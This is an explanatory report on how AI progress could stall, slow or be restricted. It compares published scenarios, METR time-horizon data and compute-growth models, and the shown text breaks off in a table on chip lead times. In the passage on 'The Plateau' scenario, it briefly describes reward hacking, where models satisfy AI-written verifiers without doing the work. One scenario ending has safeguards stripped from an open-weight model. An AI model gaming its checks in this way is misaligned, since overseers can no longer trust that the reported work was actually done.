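# Scenarios in which AI progress stalls or frontier systems are restricted

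## What counts as a stall, a slowdown and a restriction

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2020s, and many plans for work and education assume that it will keep improving. But the methods behind the recent gains could stop producing improvements, or governments could forbid companies to build or sell the strongest systems. Either would matter for long-term decisions, such as rewriting a school curriculum or choosing a degree. The two would have different causes and probably last for different lengths of time. Both are easy to confuse with the more ordinary situation in which the technology keeps improving but most organisations are slow to use it.

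Progress had not stalled as of December 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's published records that the error the company's models make in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### How developers improve frontier models

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence at a given time, including models that a company has built but not released. General-purpose models can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas older systems did one job, such as ranking search results.

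The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages in building such a model. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjust its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that its predictions improve. The error that remains is the *pretraining loss*. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *reinforcement learning*, the second stage, developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. This works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A model can therefore become far more useful while its pretraining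 loss does not change, so a flat loss alone would not prove a stall.

*Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues put its growth for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Developers have paid for this growth because of *scaling laws*, the observed regularities by which models become predictably more capable as parameters, data and compute increase. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) caution in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, that these laws describe trends in past data and do not guarantee that further scaling will bring useful gains. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of two- to sixfold a year.

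Together, the two rates multiply effective compute by roughly ten to thirty each year. Either factor can stop growing while the other continues. If chips ran short and training compute stopped growing, models could still improve through better methods, but more slowly. It is hard to say how much more slowly, because developers use most of their compute for research and need it to find those methods.

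The most widely cited measure of what models can do is the *time horizon*, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), this figure rises from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. A time horizon for one kind of work also does not apply to another. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

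Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines. Users of a closed model send requests to servers that the developer or a partner controls, and whoever controls the servers can cut off their access.

### Five situations that are easy to confuse

A *capability plateau*, or stall, is a period of years in which the best AI systems gain almost no new abilities. The ordinary gap between two releases is too short to count. In the OECD's version, described by Hobbs and colleagues, firms still adopt existing abilities and build applications on them.

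A *slowdown* means continued gains in ability at a clearly lower rate than before. Ability can still grow a great deal during a slowdown, because exponential growth at half the rate is still exponential. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI agents complete 80% of the time has doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, the length would grow about 380-fold in five years. If the doubling time rose to 14 months, it would still grow about 20-fold, so a student who had planned for a plateau would be badly wrong. Deciding whether a rate has really changed takes some care because the data are noisy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several candidate curves to past results, then compares how well each one predicts results that were held back. Epoch AI was looking for acceleration, but the method would work equally well for a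 slowdown.

A *restriction* is a binding limit, set by a government or by agreement, on building, using or releasing frontier models. A *restriction on development* prevents companies from training models above some level. One route to it is *pacing*, deliberately controlling when developers build models above a given capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for a measure of prediction error as a shared yardstick for pacing. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A promise that a company makes alone and can take back is not a restriction in this sense, but it would become one if the companies bound each other or a government enforced the limit.

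A *restriction on access* limits who may use an existing model. Such restrictions are most effective on closed models, because a government can order a company to switch off a service but cannot easily recall parameters that thousands of people have already downloaded.

*Slow adoption* is a lag in the spread of existing AI systems through firms, public bodies and daily life. Bengio and colleagues give the example of medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings but often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Such a lag is not evidence about the pace of progress in laboratories. The Government Office for Science therefore treats capability, access and adoption as separate uncertainties. In 2026 it also separated job losses from adoption, because wide use of AI and large effects on employment need not go together.

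| Situation | In laboratories | In public products | In the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability plateau | Bigger training runs and new methods add almost nothing, even on tests with room to improve | New versions are cheaper or more convenient, with few new abilities | Firms go on finding uses for existing systems; the case for ever-larger training runs weakens |
| Slowdown | Each generation beats the last, by less per year or at a much higher cost | New abilities arrive further apart | Adoption continues; gains that depend on better models come later than planned |
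| Restriction on development | Developers hold back training runs that they expect to succeed | The best product stays near the permitted level | Spending shifts towards running and adapting permitted models |
| Restriction on access | Models keep improving behind closed doors | The best models disappear or go only to approved users | Approved firms pull ahead; others fall back on older or open-weight models |
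| Slow adoption | Progress may run at any speed | Strong products are on sale | Productivity and jobs change little in many sectors |

An ordinary user would have trouble telling apart a plateau, a limit on training and a strict limit on access, because in each case the chatbot they use stops getting better. The three differ in what is happening inside the laboratories and in how they end. A government can lift a restriction in a day, which it cannot do with a plateau, and the chips and methods that accumulated in the meantime (an *overhang*) may then produce a sudden jump.

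The situations can also cause one another. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply cut their investment in larger models if past spending doesn't generate revenue. In that case, slow adoption would cause a slowdown.

### Hard cases

If a laboratory keeps improving a model without releasing it, there is no plateau, because the best system in existence is still gaining abilities. If the company chose freely to withhold the model, there is no restriction either, although the public is no better off than under one. Outsiders may be unable to tell that this is happening. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Even evaluators' access to the laboratory may not settle the matter for outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration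 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the company then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Any conclusion that progress has stalled is therefore tentative if it rests on public releases alone.

Scores on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, can stop rising because the test has no harder questions left. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction, puts the usual life of a leading benchmark at about two years. The time horizon has had the same problem. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.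 Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the test's upper limit. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the results for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

A flat line on a saturated test is no evidence of a plateau. Detecting further progress requires harder tasks, and METR added some in November 2026. With that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A rising line can also mislead if it covers only work that a computer can mark. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable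 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. That result shows a weakness at one date, and calling it a stall in judgment would require a second measurement with the same result some years later.

If abilities stood still for several years while prices fell tenfold, the definition would call this a plateau, but the economy might still change a great deal because many tasks that were too expensive to automate would become worth automating. However, current systems often do better on hard problems when they can use more compute on each answer, a technique known as *inference-time scaling*. After the price fall, a customer with a fixed budget could buy ten times as much of that compute and might get better answers from an unchanged model. Whether abilities have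 stood still therefore depends on the budget used to measure them. The sensible test for a plateau is whether the best result anyone can obtain at any realistic price has stopped improving. If cheaper compute keeps raising that result, progress has at most slowed.

Finally, a government may force one company to withdraw a model for a few weeks, as happened with two models in the United States in June 2026. This is a short restriction on access rather than a plateau, because the model still exists and other laboratories are still advancing. But if a hospital or school had built its work around the model, those few weeks could do it more damage than a year of slower progress, so it would want a substitute ready.

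### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A *scenario* is a coherent account of a possible future, and it may carry no probability. The OECD and the Government Office for Science, which produced the best-known official examples, offer their scenarios as planning aids and decline to rate how likely each one is. A *forecast* attaches a probability, or a range with stated odds, to something that observers can later check. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she already thought the forecast was much too conservative. Scenarios can't be checked against outcomes in this way, so they are less useful for learning whose judgment to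 trust.

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another occurs. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, skilled generalist forecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it recently had in six. Their estimate rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Sarma and colleagues want more questions of this type because officials cannot tell from a probability alone whether anything they do would change it.

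Sarma and colleagues defend planning for a scenario without assigning it a probability by pointing to military planning, where staff prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Let *C* be the cost of preparing for a stall and *L* the loss that the preparation would prevent if the stall came. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, when the probability of a stall exceeds *C*/*L*. If a precaution costs one unit and would save fifty, the threshold is 2%. Someone who thinks a stall has a 5% chance and someone who says 30% should then take the same precaution, without having to settle their disagreement first.

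The Government Office for Science goes further, saying that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. That seems too strong as advice for action. A planner who spends money on a scenario has implicitly judged it likely enough to justify the expense. A rough judgment is enough for cheap precautions, but when preparation costs half of what it would save, the scenario must be at least 50% likely to justify the spending, so the planner needs a forecast.

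## How published scenarios describe stalled or slower progress

Planners preparing for a stall first need an account of what AI could do once progress had stopped and who would supply it. Three research teams have published such accounts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes "The Plateau", one of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Hobbs and colleagues wrote "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows", two of the four scenarios that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published in February 2026. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, published "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", two of five scenarios, in June 2026.

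All three teams consulted experts, but they built their scenarios differently. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine researchers, reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and extended past trends mainly to make their stories concrete. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, one of which is capability. It developed its scenarios from a 2023 set. To create that earlier set, it combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five most varied and informative. Because they were voting for variety, we can't infer how likely slow progress is from its appearance in two of the five scenarios.

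### Why progress stops or slows

In "Progress Stalls", frontier models stop improving soon after 2025. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that larger models and more reinforcement learning might stop producing new abilities, developers might fail to obtain more compute and data, or investors might withdraw. The scenario also assumes that no invention as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, restarts progress. Hobbs and colleagues count the need for both conditions against the scenario, because the past suggests that some useful inventions are likely before 2030, and larger models would probably still bring some improvement, even if it was disappointing. "Progress Slows" requires much less to go wrong. The easy discoveries run out, each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, and investors become less willing to pay for the next one.

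Public caution or government policy could also bring about either OECD scenario, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the same abilities in 2030 whatever the cause. The scenarios therefore don't distinguish a plateau from a restriction on development. This matters for planning beyond 2030 because a restriction can leave an overhang, where capabilities could advance quickly once the restriction ends.

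"The Plateau" explains the slowdown in more detail. By 2026 developers have used up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial training data proves expensive and ineffective. They turn to reinforcement learning, which needs a *verifier*, software that checks whether the model has done the task. Each kind of work needs its own verifier, so companies set AI agents to write them. The models then learn to satisfy the verifier without doing the work, which is called *reward hacking*, and the verifiers written by AI are often the easiest to exploit. Meanwhile, a trade war between the United States and China raises the cost of data centres, and investors lose interest. Training runs continue to grow for about a year after that, because companies have already paid for the buildings.

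In the British scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. In "Slow Burn", the causes are a shortage of compute, the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data on specialised work. In "Open Frontier", conflict in East Asia and export controls disrupt the supply of chips. "Open Frontier" comes closest of these scenarios to making government action the main cause of slower progress, but its controls apply to hardware, not to models. The Government Office for Science deliberately leaves out interventions by the British government so that officials can test them against the scenarios.

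Hobbs and colleagues compare their stall scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Faster airliners were possible, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, but few people would pay for it. An AI plateau might likewise consist of improvements that exist but cost more than they are worth. The comparison's weakness is that engineers understood why drag rises, whereas Hobbs and colleagues cannot name a comparable law that limits AI. They compare their slowdown scenario to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers discovered many from the 1940s to the 1960s, and then far fewer once existing methods had found the easy ones. This seems the closer parallel to AI research because it doesn't require a hard limit, only methods that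 have already found most of what they can.

### What AI can do in each scenario

The OECD rates AI on nine abilities, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the stall scenario, every score is unchanged in 2030, and in the slowdown scenario, four of them rise by one level. Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario two variants, in case some abilities advance while others do not. The table shows the six abilities whose scores differ between scenarios. The other three, creativity, vision, and "knowledge, learning and memory", stay at 3 throughout.

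| Ability | Late 2024 and "Progress Stalls" | Stall variant: narrow tool | Stall variant: simple agents | "Progress Slows" | Slowdown variant: simple robots | Slowdown variant: socially limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
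| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Acting as a robot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the narrow-tool scenario, AI gets better at work such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but the skill does not carry over to other problems. In the simple-agent scenario, AI monitors its own progress well enough to do routine computer tasks for a user. In the slowdown variants, either robots learn to cope with clutter and changing light, or AI improves at written conversation but still fails in groups of people.

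These scores are coarse. The stall scenario uses scores from late 2024 as if they also described 2025. By the OECD's own figures, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete software tasks about thirteen times as long as the 2024 model GPT-4o could, at the same 80% success rate. A scale on which scores can stay the same despite a gain of that size would not be much use for detecting the start of a stall.

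In the scenario where progress stalls, a system in 2030 still resembles the best of 2025. It does short, clearly defined tasks quickly, but it needs detailed instructions and checking, invents facts and loses track during longer work. Its memory is limited to keeping notes. In the scenario where progress slows, a system can take on tasks that would take a person hours or days, and its factual answers are usually reliable. It still has trouble learning new skills on the job, and robots mostly remain in controlled places such as warehouses.

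The lowest capability setting in the British scenarios is closer to this slowdown than to the stall, and in places goes beyond it. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI in 2030 outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, writes nearly all code and can learn a little while in use. It matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks. People are still better at strategy, negotiation and decisions that depend on values, and must sometimes step in. The Government Office for Science states that even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. Testing a policy against all five British scenarios therefore doesn't test it against a stall. This seems to be a gap in a set intended to challenge policymakers, and the OECD's scenario or "The Plateau" could fill it.

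In "The Plateau", accountants and game developers use specialised agents every day, while general-purpose agents remain slow and easily distracted. After 2026, models improve mostly by getting smaller. Developers use *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, to make capable systems that run offline on a phone or laptop. This would make a big difference to users in places with poor internet connections, but it would add almost nothing to what the best systems can do.

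### The arithmetic behind the OECD's task lengths

Hobbs and colleagues also express their scenarios as time horizons for seven kinds of task, at a 50% success rate. For the stall, they double the 2025 figure once. In software, GPT-5's 137 minutes becomes 274 minutes, which the paper rounds down to 4 hours. (The paper's annex gives GPT-5's figure as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the figure METR reports. The paper's table correctly has 137.) On the trend at the time, the extra doubling would have taken about six months, so the OECD's stall in effect begins in spring 2026.

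An AI with a 4-hour time horizon can do only some of the tasks that take a person four hours. METR tested GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A stalled system would probably be similar, dependable on some half-day tasks and useless on others, and its users would have years to learn which were which. Hobbs and colleagues also note that time horizons at 80% success are five to ten times shorter, which would put the stalled system's horizon somewhere between half an hour and an hour.

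In the slowdown, each doubling takes 30% longer. This could mean that every doubling takes 9.1 months instead of 7, or that each takes 30% longer than the one before it. The annex settles the question in favour of the second reading, since the doubling time grows with each doubling and the resulting curve is slower than exponential. A constant 9.1 months would still be exponential. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

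*T*(*n*) = 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months.

If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, four doublings take 7 + 9.1 + 11.8 + 15.4 months, or about 43, compared with 28 at a constant 7 months. The roughly 56 months between late 2025 and mid-2030 would then allow about 4.7 doublings, which would bring the software time horizon to around 57 hours. This is consistent with the "2 days" that Hobbs and colleagues give. A constant doubling time of 9.1 months would have produced nearly 7 days.

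The "2 days" in the OECD paper's slowdown scenario are 24-hour days, because the paper counts every minute of the month, including nights. That is 57 hours of expert work, or about seven working days. Reading the figure as two working days would underestimate the amount of work in the scenario by a factor of more than three.

The gap between stalling and slowing depends heavily on the kind of work. For software, it is about twelvefold. For operating a computer by sight, AI can handle 3-minute tasks in 2030 under the stall and 3-hour tasks under the slowdown, because this ability started very low and was doubling every four months. For driving a car without human help, the figures are 3 hours and 10 hours. The non-software figures come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which cautions that much of the underlying data is weaker than the software data. They are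 more useful for showing how unevenly a slowdown would affect different kinds of work than for estimating any one ability.

### Companies and prices after a slowdown

"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the same capability score and differ mainly in who supplies AI and how people use it. In "Slow Burn", AI companies lose much of their market value in 2028. Credit tightens, British firms invest less and many start-ups fail, but the largest technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. Developers then concentrate on turning existing models into products. They compete on price, which makes AI cheap and favours China, with its large supply of energy and factories. Firms still give AI little autonomy, and job losses remain mostly in junior and routine roles.

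In "Open Frontier", the best open-weight models nearly catch up with the closed ones. Businesses that are short of compute choose the open models because they cost less to run. The leading developers lose value as a result, which sets off a wider market fall. By 2030, American, European and Chinese suppliers compete, and Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. Firms adapt open models to their own needs and give them more autonomy than in "Slow Burn", so productivity and job losses are both higher than in that scenario, even though the technical slowdown is the same.

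Slower progress would probably help those who are behind. Suppose the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 12 months. If time horizons double every 7 months, the leader can complete tasks about 3.3 times as long. If they double every 14 months, the leader can complete tasks only 1.8 times as long, and fewer customers would pay extra for the difference. This assumes that the followers stay 12 months behind, but that delay might change if they had been relying on the leaders' discoveries.

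"The Plateau" has two endings, which diverge in 2027 when a fictional company makes one last attempt at a better model, using five times the compute of any earlier public model. In "A Bright Winter" the new model is only slightly better. AI shares collapse and start-ups close, but tens of millions of people keep using existing tools, and doctors, programmers and others have time to adapt. In "Decentralised Mayhem" the attempt succeeds. Within months a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use the result to automate hacking. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of what the story's largest models had used two years earlier. The ban comes too late to contain the models already in circulation.

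The second ending is a useful warning against treating a plateau as permanent. The Government Office for Science has a similar worry about "Slow Burn", where developers would keep looking for new designs and a breakthrough in the 2030s could surprise institutions that had grown used to slow change. A country could also go from a stall to a restriction within about a year, as it does in this scenario, and plans made for the stall might not suit the restriction.

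### How the scenarios compare with 2026

"The Plateau" is the easiest scenario to check because it gives dates. In it, progress levels off and investment dries up by late 2026, but neither has happened. Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid improvement in November 2026, and Newsroom America mentions the recent and very successful stock market flotation of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be struggling for funds in the scenario. The scenario was more accurate about the direction of progress, since AI agents took hold first in software.

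The OECD's stall scenario was out of date almost as soon as it appeared. METR's 12-hour estimate dates from February 2026, the month the scenario was published, and is three times the level the scenario assigns to 2030. The estimate was very uncertain. METR had recently more than doubled its number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, but only from 14 to 31, and because the tasks changed, the 2025 and 2026 figures do not come from quite the same test. Even so, the lower end of the confidence interval Cotra reported, 5.3 hours, was above the scenario's 2030 level.

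The time horizon has since risen much further. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, published after METR's November 2026 update, Faisal (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is almost nine times the OECD's stall level and a little over four doublings above GPT-5, which came out about 15 months before the update. Four doublings take 43 months in the OECD's slowdown scenario, 28 months in "Progress Continues", its scenario of steady growth, and 24 months in "Progress Accelerates", in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

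The software time horizon has exceeded the one in "Progress Accelerates", the fastest of the four scenarios. This does not mean the whole scenario has come true, because it also includes AI that matches people in most or all cognitive abilities and robots that work in many industries.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examines the human completion times that METR treats as exact, although they often rest on few attempts. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for the comparison with the OECD, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount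 would also multiply the 2025 figure from which the stall level comes. The growth rate itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and only METR has the data to check this.

Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which is that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for them. Some of the rapid growth before 2025 was therefore easier than it looked. The growth since GPT-5 has been at horizons longer than 30 minutes, so this problem does little to support the stall scenario.

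Some of the evidence does not depend on time horizons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), summarises METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The OECD's evidence also ends in October 2025, so even the bottom of METR's range means that progress sped up when the stall should have been setting in.

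### Restarting the scenarios from the present frontier

A stall holds AI abilities at the level they have reached when it begins, and it cannot lower them because the models already exist. AI has already passed the OECD's 4-hour level, so a stall can no longer lead to that outcome. People in 2030 would be limited to AI at that level only if access were restricted, and the restriction would have to be unusually effective because it would need to cover open-weight models too.

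Keeping the scenario's rules but replacing its starting value fixes this. The table applies the OECD's rules first to GPT-5 and then to a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Rule | From 2 h 17 min in 2025 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stall after one more doubling | 4.6 hours | 80 hours, or two working weeks |
| Slowdown to mid-2030, first doubling takes 7 months | 57 hours | About 630 hours, or sixteen working weeks |
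| Slowdown to mid-2030, first doubling takes 3.6 months | Not applicable | Over 2,000 hours, or more than a working year |

The last figure should not be taken literally, because Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at one month, about 730 hours by their count, beyond which they doubt that the measure means much. The stall figure is more solid, although it assumes that the reported working week is about right. If the old ratio holds, it would shrink to one or two working days at 80% success. METR also compares its results to the work of a new employee or an outside contractor, who lacks an experienced colleague's background. Even with these allowances, a stall that began now would leave software firms with tools that can finish some projects of a week or two. In the OECD's version, firms hand over half a day's work at a time.

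Much of the OECD's account would still hold if the stall came later. None of the causes it gives depends on a particular year, and Hobbs and colleagues expressly allow that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The events of 2026 are evidence against the date they chose for the stall, but not much evidence about whether one could begin in 2028. Firms would still keep adopting existing tools, and they would have more to do because those tools would be stronger.

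AI is also still uneven for now. In METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. Faisal says OpenAI sees the same gap in its own data. This resembles the OECD's narrow tool and the trouble with verifiers in "The Plateau", although the models are far more capable than either team imagined for 2026. If progress stopped soon, people would probably keep an advantage in work where no computer can check the answer, such as deciding which problem is worth pursuing. Assuming the same advantage in a scenario where progress stalls in 2029 would be risky, because three more years of progress might remove it.

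Other parts of the OECD's description are now out of date, especially the claim that AI loses track in longer work and needs constant support. Its claims about robots, driving and social skills are harder to judge because METR's main measurements do not cover those areas. A planner for a care home or a building firm has less reason to discard the original scenario than a planner for a software company does.

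The British scenarios need less updating because they avoid figures for particular models and put the slowdown after 2028, but this also means nobody can say exactly when events have overtaken them. A figure tied to a date becomes outdated quickly, but readers can see when that happens and easily replace it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a stall that came a year later would leave software abilities about ten times higher, so an organisation that reviews its plans annually should update the starting value at each review.

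## The argument that computing power and money will run short

Of the possible causes of slower progress, a shortage of compute is the easiest to measure. AI models have improved as developers have used more compute each year, but factories, power stations and investors may be unable to sustain that growth. Better methods may not make up the difference, because researchers need compute to find them. If this argument is right, progress will slow towards the end of the decade even if today's training methods keep working.

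### Why abilities would follow compute

*AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that AI progress comes mainly from rapid growth in training compute. On this view, the most valuable inventions in AI are general methods that let developers use more compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the idea into a model. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the training compute and *A* a multiplier for better methods. If *A* doubles, the same chips achieve what twice as much compute would have achieved before. The time horizon depends only on the product of the two:

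*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how strongly compute matters by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differed in compute but not in method. When training compute rose by 1%, the time horizon rose by about 0.45%, so ten times the compute made it a little under three times as long. The relationship was roughly stable over about four orders of magnitude, although it weakened somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

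Falling prices are harder to reconcile with a tight link between compute and ability. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the level. An ability that at first needs a very expensive system can soon run on a cheap one. But this evidence is mostly about matching a level already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. At the frontier, compute, staff and data grew together, so the long trend doesn't show which mattered most. The comparison within families is therefore better evidence, though there is little of it.

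### Why better methods might not make up the difference

The model's second equation describes how methods improve. *E* is experimental compute, the compute that researchers use to try out ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

The number *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Methods can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental compute grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In the long run, *A* therefore grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the time horizon's growth rate.

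These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, which gives a simple formula for the doubling time:

new doubling time = old doubling time × log(old yearly growth factor of compute) / log(new yearly growth factor of compute)

Suppose a laboratory has quadrupled its compute each year while time horizons doubled every 7 months. If its compute now only doubles each year, time horizons would double every 7 × log 4 / log 2, or 14, months. If they had instead been doubling every 3.6 months, the recent pace, the doubling time would rise to 7.2 months. At that slower rate, going from 40-hour tasks to tasks of 167 hours, a working month, would take about 15 months instead of about 7.

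Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In this projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. There are hints of diminishing returns to compute in the largest Llama and Qwen models. If returns also diminish, the delay to a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

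Whitfill and colleagues also used the model to estimate algorithmic progress. They took the growth in time horizons, subtracted the part that training compute explains and attributed the rest to better methods. Their estimate of about 3.5-fold a year is within the range that Bengio and colleagues cite, but it is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

If compute stopped growing, these equations imply that methods would improve more and more slowly. Using the paper's central estimates and setting *β* to 1 for illustration, methods would improve about 7-fold in five years, compared with more than 500-fold on the old trend. The time horizon would grow only about 2.5-fold (between 1.8-fold and 3.7-fold if *β* lies between 2 and 0.5), which is one or two doublings in five years and close to the OECD's stall scenario. So if the model is right, frozen compute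 would nearly be enough to produce a plateau, even if the training methods themselves did not fail.

The weak point is the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption itself rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems speed up AI research enough to accelerate progress without more chips. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced time-horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% in the original model. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing about 1.6-fold a year, and AI systems that do research could expand that workforce much faster.

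Events in 2026 count against the strict version of the model. If compute alone explained the fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6, a laboratory that used to quadruple its compute each year would have had to increase it about 15-fold a year instead. But according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on compute grows only about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and cheaper chips add just a little to that.

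Part of the gap may come from how people count compute. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. AI's growing contribution to AI research may explain more of the gap. Chips would still matter under either explanation, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, and a laboratory with a fixed supply would have to divide it among customers, experiments and those systems. The formula probably predicts the direction of a slowdown better than its size.

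### How quickly the supply of chips and power can grow

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because each expansion takes longer than the last. Investors don't want to spend a trillion dollars at once on an uncertain return, so they pay for an expansion of perhaps tenfold, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. Bigger expansions have a longer *lead time*, the delay between planning a project and using the finished model.

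| What the laboratory must do | Size of its investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
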